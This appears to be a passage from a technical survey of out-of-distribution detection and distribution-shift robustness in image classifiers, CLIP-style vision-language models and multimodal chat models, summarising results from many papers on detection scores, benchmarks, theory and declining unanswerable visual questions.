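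*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compares zero-shot CLIP with earlier ImageNet classifiers on seven natural distribution shifts. Every CLIP model had much higher effective robustness, meaning accuracy under shift beyond what its ImageNet accuracy would predict, and the models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports high effective robustness for the zero-shot models, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

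On ImageNetV2 alone, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy drop of 6 points for CLIP and 12 for most ImageNet models. Some of the 12 points may come from how ImageNetV2 was built, since a separate analysis that corrected for statistical bias in the dataset estimated a real drop of only 3.6 points.

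Two other explanations account for little of CLIP's advantage. First, CLIP may have seen the test images during training. Its developers searched the training data for near-copies of images in 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its pictures were newer than the training data. Second, CLIP can use each test set's own class names. An ImageNet classifier has no class for "person", so on one video dataset it had to combine its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Using each dataset's own names instead of ImageNet's added about 5 points to CLIP's average effective robustness, but nearly all of the gain came from a few datasets whose classes matched ImageNet's poorly.

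### Where the robustness came from

Fang and colleagues tested five differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers that might explain its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on these images and their text with CLIP's method, and another of the same design on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both fell roughly on the line for standard ImageNet models.

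Fang and colleagues then trained a network on 15 million captioned web pictures without using the captions, and afterwards taught it ImageNet's classes using any picture whose caption contained a class name. The network used no language model, yet it was about as accurate as a CLIP trained on the same pictures. Taori and colleagues had found that training on a random fraction of ImageNet lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data did not explain the gain in robustness either. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the pictures produced almost all of the gain, and that captions mattered because they let developers use varied pictures without labelling them. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes that captions themselves add so little.

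If CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of its training data, CLIP is robust because fewer pictures are new to it. Its developers similarly write that CLIP does little about the brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on the hope that, with enough varied training data, everything will be "effectively in-distribution". They call this a naive assumption and give a counterexample. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data resembles the handwritten digits in a standard test set, and CLIP labels only 88% of them correctly, which is worse than a simple linear classifier applied to the raw pixels. Noda and colleagues' satellite photographs are a more recent example. Users who rely on robustness therefore still need some way to tell when a picture is unlike the training data.

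Adapting CLIP to a task also removes much of its extra robustness. When its developers fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's labelled training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell on four of the other shifted sets, with losses ranging from 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) to 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). The adapted models were about as robust, for their accuracy, as the best earlier ImageNet classifiers. A classifier fitted to only 16 pictures per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse under distribution shift. Fang and colleagues cite another study in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. These results weaken the practical case against detection, because companies often adapt a general model to their own data before using it.

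### Inputs with no right answer

Robustness can't help with semantic shift, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for systems such as self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots, gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on data with no dog class.

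Hendrycks and colleagues tested this directly by building the outlier set ImageNet-O alongside ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A, a transformer reached 28.2% accuracy, against 2.2% for a ResNet-50. On ImageNet-O, they measured detection with a precision-based score on which random guessing scores about 17%. The transformer scored 24.8% and the ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. The transformer did better on both sets, but its detection of unknown classes was still close to guessing.

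Models with open vocabularies make this objection weaker than it was in 2019. A user can add "dog" to CLIP's list of phrases, but someone has to think of dogs in advance because CLIP can only choose among the phrases it receives. A model that answers in free text can name the dog without a list, but its input may still lack the information needed to answer a question, as when it is asked for a diagnosis from a scan that doesn't show the affected organ.

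### Rare failures behind a good average

A single accuracy figure can also hide failures on the cases that matter. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from street photographs taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. A ResNet-50 mislabelled 27.2% of similar photographs, 28.6% of those from an older camera and 27.7% of those from 2017, so it was robust to both changes. It mislabelled 56.7% of shopfronts in France, and none of the training methods they tried helped much. If one photograph in a hundred came from France, the overall error rate would rise only from 27.2% to 27.5%, too little to notice, even though most of the French shops would be mislabelled.

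The same figures weaken the case for detection as a general safeguard, though. French photographs would cause only about 2% of the errors in that mixture, so a detector that flagged every one of them would leave the other 98%. Even the best ImageNet classifiers, at close to 91% accuracy, get about one ordinary test picture in eleven wrong. Ferreira and colleagues similarly note that out-of-distribution data can be safe and in-distribution data dangerous, and they recommend judging a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions instead of how well it recognises unusual inputs. By that standard, whether to flag a night photograph depends on whether the classifier gets it wrong, and a robust classifier should cause fewer flags.

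Errors on familiar objects can also be erratic. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a video of a swimming alligator in which the prediction jumped from frame to frame, and classifiers labeled other pictures of the same scene as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A car or robot acts on video like this, so one bad frame at the wrong moment may matter more than average accuracy.

### Uses that need the flag itself

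In some systems a detector's warning is useful even when the classifier's answer is right. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two incidents with Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's driving system disengaged. In the other, cars braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Both incidents involved familiar objects in unusual settings. The vision system had correctly recognised the traffic lights and the stop sign, so more robust recognition would not have helped.

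They recreated such scenes in a driving simulator and added odd objects, such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. The stop signs and traffic lights made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway. Twice a second, their monitor turns the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings, then prompts a language model to judge whether anything in the scene could lead the car to act wrongly. Its judgements generally agreed with those of people, and it caught different anomalies from the two conventional detectors they also tested. It was less useful for a robot arm controlled by a single trained network, which often failed for reasons a person could not have predicted from the scene. The monitor uses a broadly pretrained model to detect anomalies, so in this case better general models improved detection instead of replacing it.

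Medical imaging is another case where detection is useful. Health workers in Thailand found that a classifier for diabetic eye disease, tuned in a laboratory, did worse in their clinics. A nurse who is warned that a photograph is too dark can take another one, which is better than even the most robust model's guess from a poor image.

The right response also depends on what is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues explain that engineers can deal with a faulty camera by adjusting its settings or switching to a backup sensor, but a backup camera doesn't help when the model fails to recognise an overturned truck. When an object belongs to an unknown class, the system can't count on getting a better answer from the model, so it needs a safe action that doesn't depend on one. If a classifier returns only its best label, the rest of the system can't tell which of these responses to choose.

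Researchers still treat detection and generalisation as separate goals. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering language, image and video models, has one part on out-of-distribution detection, another on generalisation, and a third on adapting a model to new data after training.

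## The view that the methods asked the wrong question

Larger-scale pretraining and greater robustness improve the network but don't change how detection scores are computed. Li and colleagues object to the scores themselves, arguing that a classifier trained only on known classes lacks the information needed to tell whether an input came from somewhere else, so no formula applied to its outputs or features can detect outliers reliably.

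Proponents of this view don't think the task itself is hard, since a dog is easy to tell from a car or a truck. But training a network to separate cars from trucks doesn't reward it for learning what makes a dog different from both. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10's cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had in real trucks.

The older scores have the same problem. An outlier can have features close to those of the training images or seem to fit one known label well, and a normal image can look unusual by either measure.

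### Features that do not separate outliers

A distance score fails if the features of outliers and normal images overlap. To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and three outlier sets: textures, iNaturalist plants, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar objects that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). For each pairing, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of the outliers, then tested it on held-out pictures. They call this classifier an Oracle because it trains on the kind of outliers that a real detector would have to catch without having seen any in training. They treat its error, 100% minus its AUROC, as irreducible for every method that uses the same features.

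The Oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets, and a smaller experiment suggests why. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

"Irreducible" is a strong word for this, though, because the Oracle is linear and uses only features from the last layer. A curved boundary might separate more, and Lee and colleagues gained a great deal from earlier layers. Li and colleagues call the Oracle a proxy for the best feature-based method. The restriction to linear boundaries may matter little, however. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, compares linear classifiers with small neural networks, both trained with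 labels to detect outliers. Their average AUROCs were 54.3% and 54.2%, so low that the features must have held very little information for detecting outliers.

A distance score can miss an outlier even when the features capture how it differs from normal images, because most features are irrelevant to that difference. Suppose a network computes 768 independent features, each with a variance of 1 for normal images, and an outlier is shifted by six standard deviations in just one of them. The squared distances of normal images from the mean average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The shift adds only 6² = 36, so the outlier gets a larger distance than a normal image only about 74% of the time. With only 32 features, including the shifted one, it would do so about 99% of the time.

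Li and colleagues estimated this loss on the same four classifiers. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to normal and outlier features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle.

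A deployed detector can't achieve that gain, because finding the directions required examples of the outliers. Directions that work for one kind of outlier also don't carry over to others. The 32 directions that helped a small vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist plants. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount unhelpful directions using only normal data, brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

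### Doubt about which label fits

A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug, all ImageNet classes. A good classifier should divide its probability among them, which lowers the MSP even though the picture is normal. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ImageNet pictures that fit several labels. When they compared only these with ImageNet-OOD, the confidence-based scores had an AUROC of about 60%.

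The opposite also happens. The texture set includes photographs of striped surfaces, and the classifiers were about as confident on these as on ImageNet pictures, so every confidence-based score did about as well as guessing on them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures, the MSP also accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average across 14 networks and the three outlier sets. The largest logit, energy and entropy all accepted more than 60%.

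Their evidence from language is weaker. BART, a transformer trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on its usual kinds of text. With each score's threshold set to accept 95% of that text, all four scores also accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance. But the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so a model may well get them right, as BERT did with letters and face-to-face conversations. In that case, the pairs don't need to be flagged.

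### What outlier exposure costs

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis distance helped some networks with textures but gave no consistent benefit on the other sets. Adding a "none of these" class helped only when its training examples resembled the outliers in the test. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

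Outlier exposure has a more serious drawback, which is that it can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with pictures from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar class, though not handwritten digits. But it was less accurate on CIFAR-10, and it lost more than 10% in accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Training the network to have low confidence on a wide range of pictures apparently also lowered its confidence on unusual pictures of familiar classes.

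Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no loss, but they measured it on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues tested on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on two other datasets with CIFAR's classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10. The choice of data may explain part of the difference. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain ImageNet images, as the training outliers do, so the network may have learned to treat the look of downscaled ImageNet images as a sign of an outlier. That wouldn't explain a loss on the corrupted images.

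The two goals of Amodei and colleagues, detection and generalisation, conflict here. Li and colleagues add that engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves or its appearance changes slightly. The better a network does this, the harder it is to detect such changes from its answers.

### Whether more data helps or hurts ensembles

Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks are meant to measure how uncertain a network's weights remain given the training data. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited normal data, although outliers would still exist. They illustrated this by putting a Bayesian final layer on the features of a ResNet-18 and training it to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training pictures, the range of plausible weights narrowed and outlier detection got worse, until it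 was close to that of a single ordinary network.

This argument works for a final layer, because enough data will determine its weights. It is less convincing for an ensemble of whole networks. Unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would determine what a network should output for cats and dogs, but not for aeroplanes, so networks with different starting weights could still give different outputs for aeroplanes. Li and colleagues did not test that case, and in the comparisons by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles usually performed best.

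### Why the density of the data is not enough

A model that estimates the density p(x) of the training data doesn't depend on a classifier, but Li and colleagues think that it also measures the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is an outlier are

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

where ID stands for in-distribution. A generative model supplies only p(x | ID), and in general that says nothing about the ratio.

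Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a badly wrong model of the normal data detects outliers better than a perfect one. Normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The perfect model gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be an outlier, and its AUROC is about 86%. A model wrongly centred at −100 ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie, which is the correct order, so its AUROC is about 92%, the highest possible.

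They found something similar with real features. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model of a network's features. As they gradually replaced its covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 with the identity matrix, which treats all features alike, the model fitted ImageNet's features steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

Density also depends on how the data are encoded. Replacing every pixel value with its square root changes an image's density by a factor that varies from image to image. The ratio of the two densities stays the same, because the factor applies to both. Typicality has a related weakness, because it depends on which property of the data is measured. The centre of Choi and colleagues' 784-dimensional Gaussian is very unusual in its distance from the centre, since samples almost never lie near it, but ordinary in the average of its 784 values, which is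 close to 0 for nearly every sample. The right property to measure depends on the outliers.

Bayes' rule is just as much of a problem for Li and colleagues' recommendation to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability depends on p(x | OOD), the distribution of outliers, which nobody knows in advance, so it has no definite value until someone specifies that distribution. Every method in effect assumes one. Flagging low-density inputs is correct if outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs. The ratio of Ren and colleagues uses a model of damaged training data as the outlier distribution, and outlier exposure uses a collection of web pictures.

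### Earlier objections to the benchmarks

Doubts about the field's aims predate this critique. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) questioned the practice of using a second dataset as the outliers, and recommended tests in which outliers differ in meaning for a specified task. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) objected to the term. They distinguished four kinds of OOD data and warned that people might mistake progress on one kind for progress on all.

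Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted to know what the newer scores were detecting. They built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21k, aiming for pictures that differ from ImageNet's thousand classes in content but not in style. They left out every class above or below one of the thousand in ImageNet's word hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also left out all living things, because the hierarchy sorts them inconsistently. Then they spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person could tell from the known ones, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. The dataset has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. It can't be used to test detection of unfamiliar species, which are among the hardest outliers.

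They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives AUROC for five of them. ViM is a newer score that combines features and logits, and OpenImage-O is an older outlier set from a different source.

| Score | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
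| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |

ViM's lead over the MSP on the older set vanished on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beat the MSP by as much as one point. In the last column, the normal images are the paintings, cartoons and toys of ImageNet-R, which belong to known classes. All the figures are below 50%, so the scores ranked one of these images as stranger than a photograph of an unknown object more often than not, and the newer scores did so more often than the MSP. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier 98% sure of its correct answer, but the share of ImageNet-OOD that ViM rated as less familiar than the photograph fell from 99% to 62%.

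A further check used networks with random weights. These have learned nothing, so no data is in-distribution for them, and a sound detector should perform at chance. But blurred images still scored as outliers and noisy images as normal.

The comparison changes if the aim is to catch all the classifier's mistakes, including its answers on unknown classes. On ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together, the MSP reached 86.9%, ahead of the largest logit at 84.1%. The largest logit had done slightly better on new classes only because it ranked misclassified ImageNet pictures as more familiar, but a safety monitor should flag those pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin and colleagues, 2022) had already argued for this aim, as Ferreira and colleagues did later. For that purpose, doubt about the label is close to the right thing to measure, and the objection of Li and colleagues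 applies mainly when the aim is to find new classes.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, looked for the limits in theory. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only normal examples, gets ever closer to the lowest possible error as the examples accumulate, whatever outliers it later meets within a stated range. A necessary condition is that, for every share α of outliers among the inputs,

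lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) · (lowest error on normal inputs) + α · (lowest error on outliers)

This holds only if a single detector can be as good as possible on both groups at once, which is generally impossible when the groups overlap. If the same picture can be either a normal input or an outlier, the best decision depends on how common outliers are, and normal examples carry no information about that.

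Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues proved that, for detectors that apply the MSP, ODIN or energy score to a simple kind of neural network, detection is learnable against all non-overlapping outliers only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, an algorithm could then wait until it had seen every normal input and flag everything else. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has no practical value.

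If every outlier lies at least some fixed distance from every normal input, as in far-OOD tests, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and a rule based on distance to the nearest training examples is enough. Fang, Li and colleagues suspect that normal inputs and outliers overlap in some near-OOD tasks, and they left open when those tasks are feasible. They also conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such theory too pessimistic. When they let the amount of data needed differ from case to case, instead of requiring one amount that always suffices, several cases that had been impossible under the stricter requirement became learnable.

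These theorems concern what the best algorithm could learn from normal examples, while Li and colleagues criticize what ordinary classification training does learn from them. Detection could be possible in principle even if a network trained only to tell cats from dogs can't do it.

### How far the objection reaches

A score can be useful without measuring the right quantity. With the MSP, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone still rank ImageNet-OOD pictures as stranger than normal ones about 80% of the time. Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis", which *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports with two experiments, is that detection mostly works because outliers lack familiar features, without the network needing to recognise anything new in them. An aeroplane has no whiskers, so a cat-and-dog classifier may give it low logits for both classes.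 These low logits show up in the energy and the largest logit, but softmax hides them. The hypothesis also explains failures such as the dogs that landed among the cats, since dogs have most of the features that mark a cat.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that a trained classifier holds more useful information than the usual scores extract. Training gives some features small weights in the final layer, which helps tell the known classes apart but suppresses information that could separate known classes from unknown ones. Their score uses the features both before and after this weighting, and it beat earlier scores on several network designs. It can use only information already in the features, so it addresses the complaint about wasted features but not the one about overlap.

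Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced one detector's failure to a mistake in a benchmark. The "outliers" were memos, one of the classes on which the network had trained, and the detector's reference set contained memos too. The detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, while a linear classifier trained on the outliers separated them perfectly, which resembled an extreme form of the gap between detectors and the Oracle. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 91.1%.

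The gap remained after the mistake was corrected. Across 19 corrected settings, a classifier trained on the outliers scored between 87% and 100%, and no detector without access to them closed the gap. The difference was small on the corrected memo test, where the classifier scored 98.5% and the Mahalanobis distance 93.7%, but large on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the classifier scored 88.2% and the detectors at most 60%. Balachandran agrees with Li and colleagues that detectors miss differences that the network's outputs contain, but disagrees that every such failure is impossible to fix.

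Pretraining is the strongest reply to this view, and Li and colleagues' own figures support it. The table gives the share of outliers each method accepts when it accepts 95% of ImageNet images.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| CLIP, large | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
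| DINOv2, largest | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Even for the largest DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images, the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD stayed above 5%. A ceiling near 95% would be good enough for many purposes, but the best of six detectors remained well below it, which is the bigger problem. Changing the scoring function does little to close that gap. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best function beat the next best by only 2.1 points on a ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3.

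Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks. Detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, and beyond that the pretraining data mattered more. Krumpl and colleagues saw the link between accuracy and detection break down near that point. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were clearly better at detection than others with nearly the same accuracy, but they had an unfair advantage because ImageNet-OOD's pictures come from ImageNet-21k.

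Li and colleagues accept that pretraining over many classes generally improves detection and is useful for anyone who relies on a classifier's scores, but they deny that more of it will remove the mismatch. How much this matters depends on the kind of outlier. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) covers eight specialised image collections, including pictures of tissue and rock, and measures the share of outliers accepted as normal when 95% of normal pictures are accepted. The Mahalanobis distance on a separate "teacher" network accepted only 1.1% of pictures from other domains, but 81.2% of pictures from new classes within the same domain.

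## The view that pretrained models changed the problem

Li and colleagues kept the field's original idea that an outlier comes from a different source than the training data. That works for a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose training pictures anyone can look through, but it works badly for CLIP, whose training pictures came from all over the internet. Suppose a veterinary clinic uses CLIP to sort photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits, and someone uploads a horse. The clinic wants the photograph rejected, even though CLIP's training data almost certainly included many horses and CLIP would probably label the photograph correctly if "horse" were on the clinic's list.

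Miyai and colleagues conclude in their survey that an outlier for CLIP is an image that belongs to none of the classes the user names, regardless of what was in CLIP's pretraining data or what it can recognise. Earlier researchers had defined outliers as inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". There was little need to separate these two conditions for a small classifier, because it couldn't name anything outside its classes. CLIP may be able to name an object outside the user's classes, but the user doesn't want it to, so only the second half of the old definition still applies.

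### Maximum concept matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed the standard detector for this setting, maximum concept matching (MCM). Like CLIP's own classification, it compares the picture's vector with the vector of a phrase for each class name, such as "this is a photo of a cat". The cosine similarity sᵢ between the picture and class name i is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the MSP computed from these similarities:

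MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

Ming and colleagues mostly set the temperature τ to 1. They reject a picture if its score falls below a threshold that 95% of normal pictures exceed. The method needs no training on the user's classes, although setting the threshold this way requires a sample of normal pictures.

Invented similarities for the clinic show how it works.

| Picture | "cat" | "dog" | "rabbit" | Highest similarity | MCM |
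|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.350 |
| Horse | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.337 |

The horse has the higher top similarity, so a detector using only that score would rank it as more familiar than the cat. But the horse matches all three names about equally, so its MCM is close to the minimum of 0.333. A threshold of 0.34 would accept the cat and reject the horse. The differences between scores are always this small at τ = 1. In one of Ming and colleagues' tests with 100 classes, the threshold was about 0.011, compared with 0.010 for an even split.

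Softmax can hurt detection in an ordinary classifier, but it helps with CLIP. CLIP's similarities lie close together, and familiar pictures differ from outliers mainly in the gap between the best match and the rest. With ImageNet's thousand classes and the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pictures, the highest similarity alone accepted 69.1% of outliers, while MCM, which applies softmax to the similarities, accepted 42.7%. Ming and colleagues also proved that softmax at a high enough temperature accepts no more outliers than the raw similarity does, if an outlier matches every name except the best one about equally. The theorem doesn't guarantee good detection, because a wolf compared with "dog", "car" and "aeroplane" could meet that condition and still get a high score.

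The next table uses a larger CLIP model, ImageNet as the normal data, and plants, textures and two sets of scenes as the outliers.

| Score | Training on ImageNet | AUROC | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 91.5% | 38.2% |
| MSP | Final layer | 85.7% | 53.7% |
| Energy | Final layer | 93.5% | 29.4% |

The energy score did better than MCM on the same features, although Ming and colleagues present MCM as outperforming methods that require training. MCM's main advantage is that a user can change the task by typing a new list of class names. It works best with short lists. With the smaller CLIP model, average AUROC was 99.8% for ten ImageNet classes, 94.5% for a hundred and 90.8% for all thousand.

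These outliers were mostly easy ones. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test. They put ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures through CLIP and five similar models twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then without the correct name for each picture, so that every answer was wrong. Each picture was thus normal in the first run and an outlier in the second. CLIP's softmax score separated its correct answers in the first run from its errors in the second with an AUROC of 79.7%. The best of the six models reached 85.4%. Their figures imply that a threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers would also let through about 69% of the errors.

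Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more names to CLIP's list made both classification and rejection worse, so listing everything is unlikely to avoid the problem.

### Guessing the names of outliers

Fort and colleagues showed that CLIP detects outliers much better when the list of class names it is given includes the outliers' names. Users rarely know those names, so later researchers tried to guess them. One method searches a large vocabulary for words far from the known classes, and another asks a language model for suggestions.

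For hard outliers, *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a multimodal chat model a typical picture from each known class and asks for the names of things that look similar. For a husky, the paper's example answers are a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda. CLIP then compares each new picture with the known and the suggested names. The score is the highest probability among the known names minus a quarter of the highest among the suggested ones.

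On two small sets of similar ImageNet classes, this method accepted 4.5% of outliers on average, compared with 7.4% for MCM. When given the outliers' true names, it accepted 0.2%, so most of the remaining error came from not having the right names. The method did less well on ImageNet's thousand classes, where Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of at most 83.8%. Ming and colleagues got 90.8% from MCM with the same CLIP model and outliers from the same four sources. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the comparison gives little reason to add a chat model to a detector with a long class list.

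### What happened to the neighbouring fields

Miyai and colleagues also counted the papers in leading venues up to June 2024 that used models like CLIP for OOD detection and related tasks. One paper appears in two rows.

| Field | What it looks for | Papers | State of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Pictures outside the known classes | 13 | Active |
| Sensory anomaly detection | Defects in familiar objects | 6 | Active |
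| Semantic anomaly and novelty detection | Pictures of something other than the normal kind | 2 | Inactive |
| Outlier detection | Strays in an existing collection | 1 | Inactive |
| Open-set recognition | Classes held back from one dataset | 0 | Merged into OOD detection |

Semantic anomaly detection had little room left to improve, because methods already scored around 99% on its usual tests with one normal class. Versions with several normal classes usually merged them into one, which suits CLIP badly because CLIP works by telling named classes apart. Outlier detection became less useful because it had served to clean large unlabelled image collections before training, and CLIP needs few new images. Open-set recognition lost its main distinguishing feature when CLIP researchers also began to split ImageNet into known and unknown classes. However, the count covers only image research with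 models like CLIP, so a field that carried on with other methods would look inactive. The name "open-set recognition" is also still in use, for example in the title of Miller and colleagues' paper.

Industrial inspection did well partly because its definition of a defect, such as a scratch, never depended on a model's training data. The range of possible defects is also narrow enough to describe in advance, so a detector can compare a picture with phrases for a normal and a damaged version of the object. Some defects can't be put into words. A metal nut lying upside down looks wrong only next to a picture of one lying the right way up, so a version of the popular method WinCLIP also stores a few normal pictures for comparison.

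### Questions that have no answer

A multimodal chat model has no fixed list of classes. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* that it should instead recognise questions it can't answer. They created 2,095 unanswerable questions by altering multiple-choice questions about pictures in three ways. For a question about the colour of a car, they might remove the correct colour from the options, offer options from a different question, or swap in a picture without a car. A model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines to answer the altered version.

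GPT-4V answered 80.0% of the original questions correctly. For 49.0% of questions, it also declined to pick any of the remaining options when the correct one was removed. LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, answered 74.4% of the originals correctly but did both for only 0.6%. Adding "None of the above" to the options raised LLaVA-1.5's combined score to 38.8% but lowered a newer LLaVA model's from 53.2% to 29.9%.

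Later models still tend to answer when they should decline. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered science and engineering questions, for instance by masking the part of a diagram that contained the answer. They tested models with an ordinary prompt and with one that strongly urged them to decline when unsure.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary prompt | Declined, strong prompt | Answerable questions correct, ordinary prompt | Correct, strong prompt |
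|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

When a second copy of the model checked each answer, the share of questions Claude declined rose to 82.9% under the ordinary prompt, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 38.2%.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested whether models that answer unanswerable questions about a picture fail to notice that it lacks the needed information, or notice and answer anyway. It used unedited photographs and questions about details that were too small, hidden or out of frame. Eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and small versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT declined 16.3%. When asked directly whether the picture was enough to answer the question, the two groups flagged 78.0% and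 94.9% of the unanswerable questions. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models also wrongly flagged 31.6% of the answerable questions, so part of the improvement came from a greater tendency to say no.

The activations give cleaner evidence. He and Chen found the direction in one small Qwen model's activations that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging answerability. When the model was simply answering, the position of its activations along that direction still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 90.0%, so the information was present even though the model rarely acted on it.

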